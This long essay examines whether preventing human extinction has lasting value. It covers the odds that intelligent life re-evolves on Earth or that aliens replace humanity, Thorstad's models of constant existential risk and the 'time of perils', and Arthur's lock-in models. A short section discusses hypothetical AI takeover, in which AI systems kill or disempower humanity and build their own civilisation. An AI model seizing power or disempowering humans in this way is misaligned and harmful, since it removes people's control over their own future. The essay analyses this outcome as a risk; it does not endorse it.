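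The 25% also assumes that aliens are equally likely whether all life on Earth dies or mammals survive but never produce another technological species. But if evolution failed to produce intelligence again over a billion years, that would be evidence that intelligence is hard to evolve anywhere. In the extreme case where intelligence is equally likely to be easy everywhere or hard everywhere, each kind of replacement still has a 50% chance, but either both happen or neither does, so the region stays empty half the time instead of a quarter.

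### The argument that intelligence is rare

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year life, although the pace of evolution and the lifespan of a star have no obvious connection. One would expect intelligence to take either far less time to evolve than a star lasts or far more. If it took far less, it should have appeared on Earth much earlier. If it takes far more, most planets never produce it, and the few that do must produce it before their star dies, probably late in the star's life. Carter concluded that intelligence is rare.

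Carter's model assumes that life has to pass through several "hard steps", changes that intelligence requires and that typically take longer than a planet stays habitable. With n hard steps, the chance of completing them all within time T grows as Tⁿ. On planets where life completes them, each step and the time left over at the end both last about T/(n + 1) on average. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) apply this to Earth in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. If complex life has 1.1 billion years left out of a total of 5.4 billion, n is about four. Carter initially proposed one or two steps because he thought much more time remained, and raised the number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

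Estimates of the remaining time have since grown again. As the Sun brightens, the weathering of rocks should draw carbon dioxide out of the air until plants starve. According to the *White Paper on Phototrophic Biosignatures* (2026), a 1982 estimate was that photosynthesis would last another 100 million years or so, and a 1992 estimate was about a billion. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) raised the figure for land plants to as much as 1.86 billion years, because carbon dioxide may fall more slowly than earlier models implied and may even rise for a while. In that case, heat would kill the plants before they starved. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) found that this figure is still plausible under a wide range of geological assumptions, and that a lifespan of more than about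 a billion years is very likely. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, used a three-dimensional climate model and estimated 1.84 billion years, if plants can live on one part per million of carbon dioxide.

The extra time helps a successor species because the species has longer to evolve and because the hard-steps formula now gives about two hard steps instead of four.

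In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) turned Carter's argument into a Bayesian calculation covering four transitions: the origins of life, of complex cells, of sexual reproduction and of human-like intelligence. For each transition, they first treated every order of magnitude of the average waiting time, up to 10¹⁹ years, as equally likely. They then updated on the fossil dates, correcting for the fact that observers arise only on planets where every transition has succeeded. This raised the probability that a planet like Earth has less than a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of producing intelligence from 29% to 89%. The observable universe contains about 10²⁴ stars, so at such odds we may well be alone in it.

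The fossil dates are good evidence against fast transitions, but they are little help in separating slow transitions from extremely slow ones. If a transition typically takes longer than Earth's lifetime, the fossils on a planet where intelligence evolves look much the same whether the typical wait is a hundred billion years or a million times that. Estimates of how slow the transitions are therefore depend on the prior. In a version with three transitions, capping each average wait at 40 billion years would leave a 10% probability that intelligence has a better than one in ten chance of evolving on a planet like ours. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this cap is unreasonably low, and they may be right, but their case that intelligence is uncommon is stronger than their case for any particular degree of rarity.

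Much also depends on whether our own existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily. On Carter's reasoning it is not, because observers always find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved. A rival principle, the self-indication assumption, gives more weight to theories in proportion to the number of observers they imply. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that adopting it makes intelligence likely on planets like Earth, but they are wary of it because it would also make an enormous or infinite universe practically certain without any astronomical evidence.

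*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) describes another objection, from Whitmire, that people should weigh evidence they already have as they would have before learning it. Life on Earth would then favour the theory that life starts easily. This reasoning works if the evidence is that life arose on this particular planet, but not if it is only that life arose somewhere, because a large enough universe would almost guarantee that whether or not life starts easily.

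### The case against hard steps

Carter ruled out fast evolution because he could think of no reason why intelligence should have arrived so late if it was easy to evolve. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) suggest that humans arrived late because the atmosphere took a long time to accumulate enough oxygen for them. People need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and open fires need about 88%. The atmosphere did not reliably reach the level people need until about 400 million years ago, after 91% of Earth's history had passed.

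Each supposed hard step also seems to have happened only once, which could be because the steps are difficult, but Mills and colleagues offer two other explanations. Earlier instances may have died out without leaving a trace. The amoeba *Paulinella*, for example, acquired its own photosynthetic organelles 90 to 140 million years ago, independently of the ancestors of plants. It has only three known species, and if it had died out in the distant past, palaeontologists would almost certainly not have recognised what it was. Or the first lineage to take a step may have filled the niche and kept all later ones out.

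They present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, which they do not claim to have falsified. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a version of their calculation in which two transitions had to wait for oxygen. Fast rates became more likely, but over 60% of the probability still went to rates that give intelligence less than one chance in a trillion of evolving. That result depends on the same generous prior for slow transitions, so it's unlikely to persuade anyone who rejects the prior.

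### What would have to evolve again on Earth

If other mammals survive, much of this debate doesn't affect whether a successor to humans would evolve on Earth, because life, complex cells, animals and an oxygen-rich atmosphere would already exist. Only the last step would remain, from a clever mammal to a species with language and technology, and whether that step is hard is an open question. How rare life is in the universe therefore doesn't settle whether MacAskill's estimate is right.

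Suppose this step happens at a constant rate and Earth stays habitable for another billion years. The chance that the step happens in that time is 50% if the average wait is 1.4 billion years, and 95% if it is 340 million years, about as long as there have been vertebrates on land. The chance falls to under 10% if the average wait is 10 billion years, and to 1% if it is 100 billion. Extending the habitable period to 1.8 billion years raises these last two figures only to 16% and 2%, so a longer-lived biosphere helps little if the step is very hard.

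Mills and colleagues give some reasons to think human extinction would not permanently end technological intelligence on Earth. Crows and octopuses use tools, and nearly every ability that seems necessary for technology exists in some form in other lineages. Human-like intelligence may even have evolved several times among our close relatives, with *Homo sapiens* driving the others to extinction. If our presence stops other species from evolving such intelligence, our disappearance would remove that obstacle.

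Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, disagree about this step. They argue that the two great barriers to technological life are the genetic code and symbolic language. A code is useless without something to interpret it, and the interpreter depends on the code, so the two must develop together. In their analysis, only a narrow range of evolutionary paths leads through such a bottleneck, and small disturbances push a population off them. This is a conjecture, and they do not estimate how long evolution would take to get through. But if language is a barrier of this kind, other mammals could go on using tools and alarm calls for a billion years without starting a civilisation.

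A catastrophe that left only microbes would make re-evolution far less likely. Humans evolved about 1.8 billion years after the first complex cells, and that is roughly all the time left, even on the generous estimates.

### Replacement by aliens

Hanson and colleagues approach the question of aliens by asking why humans have appeared so early in the history of the universe. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some roughly two thousand times longer. If the chance of intelligence grows as Tⁿ, planets around long-lived stars should eventually produce nearly all of it. More than 99% of advanced life should then appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

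Their explanation is a deadline. Some civilisations, which they call "grabby", expand quickly and prevent others from arising in the space they control. A civilisation like ours can therefore appear only before the space around it fills up. The model has three parameters:

- **The power n.** Earth's history suggests a value between 3 and 12, and they take 6 as a middle estimate.
- **The rate at which grabby civilisations appear.** They estimate it by assuming that our date is typical of the dates when such civilisations begin.
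- **The speed of expansion.** We see no alien-controlled regions in the sky, which suggests more than half the speed of light. At such speeds, most aliens close enough for us to see would already have arrived, and we would not be here.

"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" concludes that grabby (rapidly expanding) alien civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume and that our descendants could meet them in about 200 million to 2 billion years. If humans die out, nobody from Earth would travel outwards to meet them, so they would take roughly twice as long to get here.

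The model assumes that such aliens exist and that our date is a fair sample of theirs, so it cannot show that they exist. It also depends on hard steps, so the objections of Mills and colleagues apply to it. We may also seem early because red dwarfs, the most common kind of long-lived star, are inhospitable. Because we do not orbit one, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that some factor makes them over 10,000 times less hospitable than the Sun. If astronomers confirm this, it will explain most of why we seem early and remove the main reason to believe in a deadline.

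The model in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) has no hard steps. Galaxies occasionally start waves of expansion, for example by self-copying machines, that make the space they cross unfit for new observers. If the waves moved at a tenth of the speed of light and only one galaxy in a million had ever started one, they would have filled half the universe by now. At ten times that rate they would have filled 99.9%, and at a tenth of it about 7%.

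Our own empty surroundings do little to settle which of these is right. They fit both a nearly empty universe and a nearly full one, because in a nearly full universe only people in the remaining gaps would be around to look. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) points out that the nearly full picture conflicts with the usual assumption in cosmology that our surroundings are typical. Under the self-indication assumption, Kipping finds that the best-supported universe is about 63% full, since that balances a high rate of new civilisations against the room left for them.

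Searches of the sky can detect only conspicuous aliens. An infrared survey found no galaxy whose inhabitants were obviously using much of its starlight, but *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could expand without giving off so much waste heat. Quiet expansion would undermine the speed estimate in Hanson's model, but it would not make our region any less likely to fill up.

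MacAskill's 50% estimate for aliens probably reflects how far he trusts models like these. He cites Hanson and colleagues and a paper by S. Jay Olson. Olson's paper derives its predictions from the self-indication assumption, so anyone who rejects that assumption has a reason to choose a lower number.

### When replacements come too late to matter

Either kind of replacement would probably take hundreds of millions of years, so the 75% discount applies only to civilisations that could last at least that long. If humanity, once saved, faced a one-in-a-million chance of extinction each year, it would almost certainly be gone before a successor evolved. By the two-state formula, a 50% chance of re-evolution within 500 million years would then reduce the value of saving humanity by only 0.14%, even if the successors were just as good. If humanity could last for trillions of years, a gap of a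 few billion years would be a small loss, and nearly the whole discount would apply. Replacement therefore weakens the argument for preventing extinction most in the very long futures that longtermists usually rely on.

### Who occupies the future

In those long futures, preventing extinction partly decides who occupies our region of space, so judging its value requires comparing a human future with other civilisations' futures as well as with an empty one. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* considers the limiting case in which others would use all the same resources if humanity did not. The value humanity adds then depends entirely on whether it would use them better than the average spacefaring civilisation. The post finds that little progress has been made on this question, but suggests that humans have an advantage if there are no objective moral truths, presumably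 because our descendants are more likely than strangers to share the values we are judging by.

Someone who knows nothing about the replacements could reasonably start by assuming that they would be equally good in expectation. But the value of preventing extinction depends heavily on this assumption. On MacAskill's probabilities, the table shows that value falling from 63% to below zero as k rises from 0.5 to 1.5.

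*Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?* argues that in an otherwise empty universe, extinction is so much worse than other disasters that people should accept a lower expected value in return for less risk, following Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential disaster. If there are valuable aliens, it argues, people should maximise expected value instead. This contrast is too sharp, because someone who maximises expected value never gives any of it up for safety, with or without aliens. But aliens who could replace humanity do make extinction less bad compared with other bad outcomes, so a plan that slightly raises the risk of extinction in exchange for a much better society becomes easier to justify.

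### Extinction and AI takeover

Human extinction caused by an asteroid or a pathogen would leave the region vacant, at least for a while. But if AI systems killed or disempowered humanity, they would probably build a growing civilisation, as MacAskill argues in the Forethought essay, and that civilisation would plausibly keep aliens out. Because the replacement would be immediate and nearly certain, the long-run value of preventing an AI takeover is close to 1 − k, where k here is the relative value of the AI civilisation. This long-run value is about zero if the AI civilisation would be as good as ours, and it isn't discounted for replacement at all if the AI civilisation would be worthless.

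Some people think that any civilisation is better than none but that nobody can predict which civilisations would be better. This view gives them a long-run reason to deflect asteroids but none to prevent an AI takeover, which would still leave a civilisation. MacAskill expects most readers to judge that an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one. He argues that they should then be equally willing to compare, say, a future dominated by the United States with one dominated by China. He grants that human-led futures may resemble each other far more than they resemble an AI-led one, but thinks human-led futures still differ dramatically in value.

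An AI takeover can also happen without extinction. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a superintelligent AI that creates a future of almost no value but conserves *Homo sapiens* much as people conserve giant pandas. Humanity survives, but the long-run loss is about as great as if it had died out and nothing had replaced it. Conversely, biological humans could disappear but leave digital descendants whose lives matter as much as ours. Greaves and MacAskill count such descendants as human, so by their definition this would not be extinction.

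### Collapse and recovery

Civilisational collapse is much easier to recover from than extinction, because the survivors would still have language and human brains. Farming arose independently in several parts of the world within several thousand years of the end of the last ice age, which suggests that people who lost it would develop it again. They would be less certain to redevelop industry, because it has arisen only once and a second attempt would lack the coal and oil that were easiest to reach.

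Suppose a collapsed civilisation takes 10,000 years on average to recover, with the same chance of recovery each year. If the survivors do not die out first, the chance that they have still not recovered after 100,000 years is about 1 in 22,000, and even 100,000 years is very short on the timescale of the far future. A collapse could still have lasting effects if the rebuilt civilisation had different values or institutions from ours and kept them.

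## Whether survival is a lasting state

Preventing extinction has lasting value only if the survivors can expect to go on surviving for a very long time.

Greaves and MacAskill think humanity can survive for a very long time. *Homo sapiens* has lasted 200,000 years, which suggests that natural dangers alone would leave it at least another 87,000 years on average. Mammal species typically last between half a million and six million years. Because humans have technology and live all over the planet, longer benchmarks may also apply, such as the 30 to 100 million years between mass extinctions or the billion or so years that Earth should stay habitable. A civilisation spread across the solar system could last more than five billion years, and one spread across many stars about ten trillion. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figure of 10¹⁴ future lives assumes a million years on Earth at 10 billion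 lives per century. Settling the solar system would raise it to about 10²⁷, even without digital people.

Most of these benchmarks measure natural dangers, whereas people who think extinction is likely worry about human-made ones, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. The survival records of other mammals don't reflect those dangers, and the brightening Sun sets only an upper limit on how long people can live on Earth. Ord put the natural risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10,000 and the total risk at 1 in 6. If the natural risk were the only one and stayed constant, humanity could expect about another million years, compared with five centuries at a constant risk of 1 in 6 per century.

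Greaves and MacAskill point out that the expected number of future lives is not very sensitive to bad possibilities. A 50% chance of no future only halves it, while a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years multiplies the cautious figure by a hundred. That is a good answer if humanity faces one dangerous century, but if the same danger recurs every century, the chance of a long future shrinks each time.

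### What a constant risk does to the value of survival

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, works this out with a model that he takes from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Let each century of human existence be worth v, and let r be the risk of extinction in each century, the same for ever. The expected value of the future is then

v · (1 − r) / r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth nearly a thousand.

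Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The cut prevents a catastrophe with probability f · r. When it does, it saves this century and everything expected to follow, which is worth v / r in total. Multiplying the two gives a value of

f · v

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on the level of risk, r. A higher r makes it more likely that the cut prevents a catastrophe, but it proportionally reduces the expected value of the future that is saved. Halving a 20% risk is therefore worth as much as halving a 2% risk, and removing this century's risk entirely is worth only as much as one century of survival.

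High risk does lower the value of a cut if the cuts compared are equal in percentage points. A cut of a tenth of a percentage point is worth half a century when the risk is 0.2%, but only 1/200 of a century when it is 20%. Which comparison is fairer depends on how much risk a given amount of money can remove. A tenth of a percentage point may also be much cheaper to remove when risk is high.

Thorstad tries several ways of making risk reduction more valuable. Removing all risk for N centuries is worth only N centuries. Cutting the risk by 10% in every century for ever is worth only five ninths of a century at a 20% risk. Assuming growth raises the value more. If the value of a century grows with the square of time, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 4.5 present centuries at a 20% risk and almost 50,000 at 0.2%. His later version of the paper, *High risk, low reward*, adds growth with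 the cube of time, the pattern in Tarsney's space-settlement model. The same cut is then worth about 60 centuries at a 20% risk and 75 million at 0.2%. The faster the future could grow, the more value a high constant risk removes.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, uses the same reasoning against a well-known calculation by Bostrom. Bostrom argued that if Earth can support 10¹⁶ more lives over the next billion years, lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth 100 million lives. The calculation holds if the reduction is in cumulative risk over the whole billion years. But at a constant risk, even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long requires a risk below about two in a million in every century, which making the present century slightly safer would not achieve.

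Thorstad also recalculates the cost-effectiveness of a $250 billion biosecurity programme that Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had assessed. One of their three methods put its cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. If the programme lowers biological risk for only one century, and total risk is 1% per century, he gets $1,800 to $5,000. With a total risk of 20% per century, he gets $35,000 to $100,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

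### The asteroid survey

The Spaceguard Survey, which NASA began in the 1990s, searches for asteroids that could hit the Earth. By 2012 it had cost $71 million and had found over 90% of the nearby asteroids at least a kilometre wide. Greaves and MacAskill assume that an impact by an asteroid at least ten kilometres wide would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that advance warning would reduce this chance by a twentieth. On those assumptions, every $100 spent on the survey lowered the risk of extinction by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. If there are 10¹⁴ future lives, every $100 saved an expected 0.05 lives, twice the 0.025 saved by spending $100 on bednets against malaria.

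The 10¹⁴ lives require humanity to last a million years. Suppose instead that the total risk of extinction is a constant 0.1% per year. Humanity can then expect to last another thousand years, or 10¹¹ lives at 10 billion per century, and $100 spent on the survey saves 0.00005 lives. Bednets then save 500 times as many lives per dollar. For the survey to match bednets, humanity must expect to last about another 500,000 years, which means a total risk of at most 1 in 500,000 per year.

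Some work to prevent extinction can still be worthwhile even if the risk stays constant. Greaves and MacAskill guess that $1 billion of well-chosen work on AI safety would lower the risk of existential catastrophe by at least 0.001 percentage points, or 10⁻¹² per $100. With 10¹¹ lives ahead, that is 0.1 lives per $100, still four times the figure for bednets. They concede that no hard quantitative evidence supports the guess. If it is roughly right, this work would be a very good project even without a future of millions of years, but the far future would no longer outweigh everything else.

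In his paper on the scope of longtermism, Thorstad accepts that Spaceguard may be a case where long-term benefits outweigh short-term ones. He adds that accounting for other existential risks might substantially reduce the expected number of future lives.

### The time of perils

People who think the risk is high rarely expect it to stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a dangerous period between acquiring the power to destroy themselves and learning to control it. Thorstad uses the term "time of perils hypothesis" for the claim that risk is high now but will soon fall to a low level. Ord calls the state that would follow "existential security", in which the total risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low.

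Suppose the perilous period lasts N centuries, including this one, with a risk of r in each, and the risk then drops for ever to a much lower level. Let V be the expected value of the future from the moment of safety. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is now worth

f · v · [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f · r · (1 − r)^(N−1) · V

The first part is never more than one century. The second can be enormous. It multiplies the chance that the action prevents a catastrophe, f · r, by the chance of surviving the remaining perilous centuries and by the value of the safe future. Thorstad's figures for a 10% cut in a 20% risk, measured in present centuries, are:

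| Risk per century afterwards | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The perilous period has to be short and the later risk has to be very low, and both conditions are hard to meet. For humanity to have an expected future of a million years, the later risk must be about 1 in 10,000 per century. Ord estimates that natural risks alone are about that high, so human-made risk would have to disappear almost entirely.

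If both conditions hold, though, high risk today can make prevention more valuable. The factor r · (1 − r)^(N−1) in the second part of the formula grows with r until r reaches 1/N. With five perilous centuries, it peaks at a risk of 20%, where it is more than four times its value at 2%. Thorstad's conclusion that pessimism weakens the case for reducing risk therefore depends on rejecting the time of perils hypothesis, or on expecting the perilous period to be long.

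The risk also doesn't have to drop suddenly. If it is 1 in 4 this century, 1 in 9 in the next, then 1 in 16, 1 in 25 and so on, a civilisation has a 1 in 2 chance of surviving for ever, even though the risk takes about a hundred centuries to fall to 1 in 10,000. A slower decline achieves much less. If the risk is 1 in 5 this century, then 1 in 6, 1 in 7 and so on, the expected number of future centuries is infinite, but only about 58 of them fall within the next billion years. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, by Muñoz Morán, extends the model to more complex risk patterns and to reductions that last for different lengths of time.

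### Routes to existential security

Pessimists think the risk is high because technology has become so destructive. Future technology will be even more powerful, so a fall in risk would need some explanation. Thorstad examines three reasons for expecting the risk to fall anyway and finds none good enough.

Settling space is the most familiar proposal for making humanity's survival last. It would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession. But Ord estimates that nearly all the danger comes from other sources, mainly engineered pathogens and misaligned AI. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could stop a superintelligent machine in control of the Earth, or that people able to engineer a deadly pathogen would be unable to get it to another planet. Settling other star systems would give more protection, since a threat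 limited by the speed of light would take years to arrive. But at a risk of 20% per century, humanity has only about a 1% chance of surviving the next two thousand years, and spreading to other stars could well take longer.

Even many distant settlements reduce the risk of extinction only to the extent that their dangers are independent. If ten planets each face an independent 20% risk of dying out per century, the chance that all ten die out in the same century is about 1 in 10 million. But if a hundredth of each planet's risk comes from threats that would reach every planet, the total risk cannot fall below 0.2% per century, and humanity can expect to survive at most 500 centuries, however many planets people settle. *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024), a reply to Thorstad, accepts that settlement might create new existential risks or greatly multiply suffering. It argues only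 that the possibilities leave an astronomical amount at stake, not that settlement will make humanity safe.

Better defences are the subject of what Thorstad considers probably the best argument for the time of perils. In a 2020 economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, society divides its workers between producing consumer goods, C, and producing safety, H. The risk at any time is proportional to

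C^ε / H^β

where ε and β measure how strongly consumption raises the risk and safety lowers it. As people get richer, an extra purchase adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying. They should therefore move workers into safety. Under a range of assumptions the risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero quickly enough to give humanity a real chance of lasting billions of years.

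Thorstad objects that the model attributes risk to consumption, when the worst risks come from technology. The safety sector uses technology too, and some safety technologies are themselves dangerous. A system that can deflect asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it, and Ord himself thinks developing one would be a mistake. The model also assumes that society spends the right amount on safety, but each country would rather let others pay, and most of the people who would benefit don't yet exist. These objections show that Aschenbrenner's proof does not carry over to the real world. They mostly don't challenge his basic mechanism, that richer people are willing to pay more for safety, but it may not work fast enough.

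Sagan and Ord put more hope in wisdom. Ord compares humanity to an adolescent who may grow more prudent, patient and united. Thorstad objects that neither explains why this should happen soon or how far it would lower the risk. He argues that because several countries already have at least 5% of the world's population, a single world government would have at most twenty times as many people to protect as each of them does. That factor is well short of the reduction in risk that pessimists need. Voters would also probably reject a government much more patient than they are. The figure of twenty is weaker evidence than it seems, because it measures how much more a government would have at stake, not how much safer the world would become. A moderate increase in effort might reduce some risks greatly and others hardly at all. Still, those who expect humanity to become wiser need to show what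 would cause the change, and whether institutions could preserve it is a further question.

Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI will end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply to him, considers this possibility and argues that humanity faces the danger of superintelligence only once: either superintelligence proves impossible, or people survive its arrival, or they don't. A benign superintelligence might then neutralise the remaining threats.

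The first half of this argument isn't enough on its own. Suppose AI accounts for 15 points of a 20% risk, and that this part disappears after a single trial. The other 5% per century still leaves only 19 expected centuries. There may also be more than one trial, since different groups could go on building different systems, and each new design might fail in its own way. If the second half is right, almost no background risk remains, because some AI system or its owners would have enough power to prevent anyone on Earth from doing something catastrophic. Survival could then last under a very bad government as easily as under a good one.

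### How much credence lasting safety needs

None of these routes looks reliable, but the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argued in *Rule high stakes in, not out* (October 2025) that they don't have to be. He says a 1% chance that the stakes are extremely high is enough to make them high in expectation, whatever the other 99% looks like, unless some equally credible possibility cancels it. Showing that the time of perils hypothesis is "probably false" therefore doesn't show that reducing risk has low value. Tarsney's averaging over uncertain rates relies on the same point.

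The larger the future that safety would lead to, the smaller the credence can be. The asteroid survey discussed earlier needs 5 × 10¹³ expected lives to match bednets. For each size of future, the table shows how likely humanity must be, after escaping the asteroid, to survive all its other dangers and reach a future of that size.

| Safe future | Lives | Credence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A million years on Earth | 10¹⁴ | 50% |
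| The same, with digital people | 10¹⁸ | 1 in 20,000 |
| The solar system, without digital people | 10²⁷ | 1 in 20 trillion |

A 1% credence in the first of these futures gives 0.0005 lives per $100, a fiftieth of the figure for bednets. Chappell's 1% is enough to match bednets only if safety also leads to space settlement or digital minds. The argument's arithmetic is sound, but it requires a credence in a very large future as well as in a safe one.

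Thorstad replied in December 2025 with *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*. He complains that longtermists assign a convenient probability to a claim instead of giving evidence for it. Anyone can invent scenarios with enormous stakes, such as a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever. Thorstad would give that one a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. He argues that most detailed claims about the far future must have tiny probabilities, because so many of them compete. The time of perils hypothesis, in the form that supports the largest estimates, requires risk to be 10–20% this century, to fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and then to stay low for a million or a billion years. Thorstad sees no obvious reason to give this combination a probability near 1%, or even near 10⁻¹⁵.

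Chappell replied in the comments on that post that he was explaining how expected value works and had offered the 1% as an illustration. He had already made an exception for possibilities that cancel out, and he finds endless carols far less credible than lasting safety.

Chappell is right that a critic has to show the hypothesis to be negligible, not just improbable. Thorstad is right that a number needs support, but 10⁻¹⁵ needs it as much as 1% does. His list also makes the hypothesis look less likely than it has to be. The case for the asteroid survey doesn't require high risk today, since it works equally well if the world is already fairly safe. The other claims support one another, because whatever made the risk fall by a factor of 10,000 could well keep it down. A later lapse needn't remove most of the expected future either, because one century with a 20% risk removes only a fifth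 of what would follow it. And most people have a lasting reason to work towards safety because they want to avoid extinction, whereas nobody is working towards the carols. These points make a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ hard to defend, though they don't establish 1%.

A remaining difficulty is that the credence in reaching safety has to apply to the worlds in which someone averted a disaster. A world that only just escapes an engineered plague is probably more reckless than average, and so less likely to reach safety afterwards. This concern doesn't apply to a world rescued from an asteroid, because needing that rescue is not evidence of how careful people are.

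Tarsney's worry about tiny probabilities applies here too. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas use "Recklessness" for the view that a big enough prize can always outweigh a tiny probability. They treat it as one horn of a trilemma, so anyone who rejects it must accept one of two other implausible views. The philosopher Bradley Monton has proposed ignoring probabilities below about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, while the mathematician Émile Borel set the threshold at one in a million.

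Greaves and MacAskill reply that society's chances of making a difference are not that small. People wear helmets to reduce a one-in-a-million risk of dying, and $1 billion spent on AI safety might have a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting catastrophe. This defence is weaker if safety might not last. With a 1% credence in lasting safety, the 1 in 100,000 becomes 1 in 10 million, which is small enough for Borel to ignore but not for Monton. The whole asteroid survey had about a 1 in 3 billion chance of preventing extinction, which Borel would ignore even if lasting safety were guaranteed. Multiplied by a 1% credence in lasting safety, that chance is still thousands of times above Monton's limit, but with Thorstad's credence of 10⁻¹⁵ it is far below. Thorstad adds that longtermists rely on small credences in the same way when they discuss population size, decision theory and competing moral duties,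 and that each one lowers the joint probability further.

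## How early choices become hard to reverse

Present actions could affect what kind of civilisation survives in the long run, as well as whether one does, but only if some process takes a choice that could have gone either way and makes it hard to undo. Economists have studied such a process in markets where a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it.

### A race between two technologies

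Suppose people on an island get their first cars, and no law tells them which side of the road to use. Both sides are equally good at first. Once one side is ahead by chance, joining the majority is safer, and before long everyone drives on that side. Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) uses this example to introduce increasing returns, in which each adoption of an option makes it more attractive to the next person.

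His model of the process, best known from a 1989 article, has two technologies, A and B. People arrive one at a time in random order and choose one for good. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B, but everyone also cares how many people have already chosen each. For someone who prefers A, the payoffs are

a + r · n_A from A, and b + r · n_B from B

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters, r is the value that each of them adds, and a is larger than b. This person chooses A unless B's lead is greater than (a − b) / r. People who prefer B have a similar threshold in the other direction.

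As an example, let each earlier adopter add one point, and let everyone's favourite carry a bonus of 2.5 points:

| Arrival | Prefers | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Chooses | A's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2.5 | 0 | A | 1 |
| 2 | B | 1 | 2.5 | B | 0 |
| 3 | A | 3.5 | 1 | A | 1 |
| 4 | A | 4.5 | 1 | A | 2 |
| 5 | B | 3 | 3.5 | B | 1 |
| 6 | A | 5.5 | 2 | A | 2 |
| 7 | A | 6.5 | 2 | A | 3 |
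| 8 | B | 5 | 4.5 | A | 4 |

The eighth person prefers B but takes A anyway, and so will everyone who comes later, because A's lead can now only grow.

One technology's lead over the other follows a random walk, going up or down by one with equal probability, until either technology is three ahead, which is an absorbing barrier. The walk reaches a barrier after nine adoptions on average, and the chance that the race is still open after fifty is about 1 in 1,000. The order in which people arrive decides the winner, so knowing everyone's preferences is not enough to predict it. If three people who prefer A arrive before three who prefer B, all six choose A, but if the same people arrive in the opposite order, all six choose B.

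A small push can matter a great deal early on. Giving A one free adopter before the race starts raises its chance of winning from 1/2 to 2/3. Once B has won, giving A a free adopter has no effect, and Arthur points out that small taxes and subsidies stop working too. When A leads by 100, even someone who prefers B needs a subsidy of more than 97.5 points to choose it, and the required subsidy rises with every further adoption. Stronger preferences keep the race open for longer but make each push less effective. With bonuses of 49.5 points, the race lasts 2,500 adoptions on average, and one free adopter raises A's chance of winning by only one percentage point.

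The better technology doesn't always win. Suppose everyone has the same tastes, and technology A's value to a user starts at 10 points and rises by 1 with each adopter, while B's starts at 8 and rises by 3. Everyone chooses A, although from the third person onwards they would have got more if everyone had chosen B. Arthur suspects that something like this happened to steam cars. Between 1896 and 1898 one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars, manufacturers switched to petrol, and petrol's small lead proved impossible to overcome.

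The result depends on returns that keep rising. If each adoption makes an option less attractive, as when hydroelectric dams use up the best sites, the market in Arthur's model splits evenly whatever the order in which adopters arrive. If the benefits of adoption level off, both technologies may survive. The barriers are also absorbing partly because, in the model, nobody reconsiders a choice and no third technology appears. The model therefore explains how the world could enter one state rather than another, but it assumes that the world then stays there.

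### Lasting influence without a winner

Feedback can preserve an early accident even if no option takes over. A Pólya urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Each time a ball is drawn at random, it is returned with another of the same colour. As the draws continue, the proportion of red balls settles at a random value, which *Infinite-color randomly reinforced urns with dominant colors* (2021) notes is a general property of such sequences. From this starting point, every final proportion between 0% and 100% is equally likely.

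The first draw has a permanent effect. The expected final proportion of red is two thirds if the first ball drawn is red and one third if it is black. Later draws matter less. Adding one red ball to an urn that already holds 500 of each colour raises the expected proportion of red by only 0.05 percentage points.

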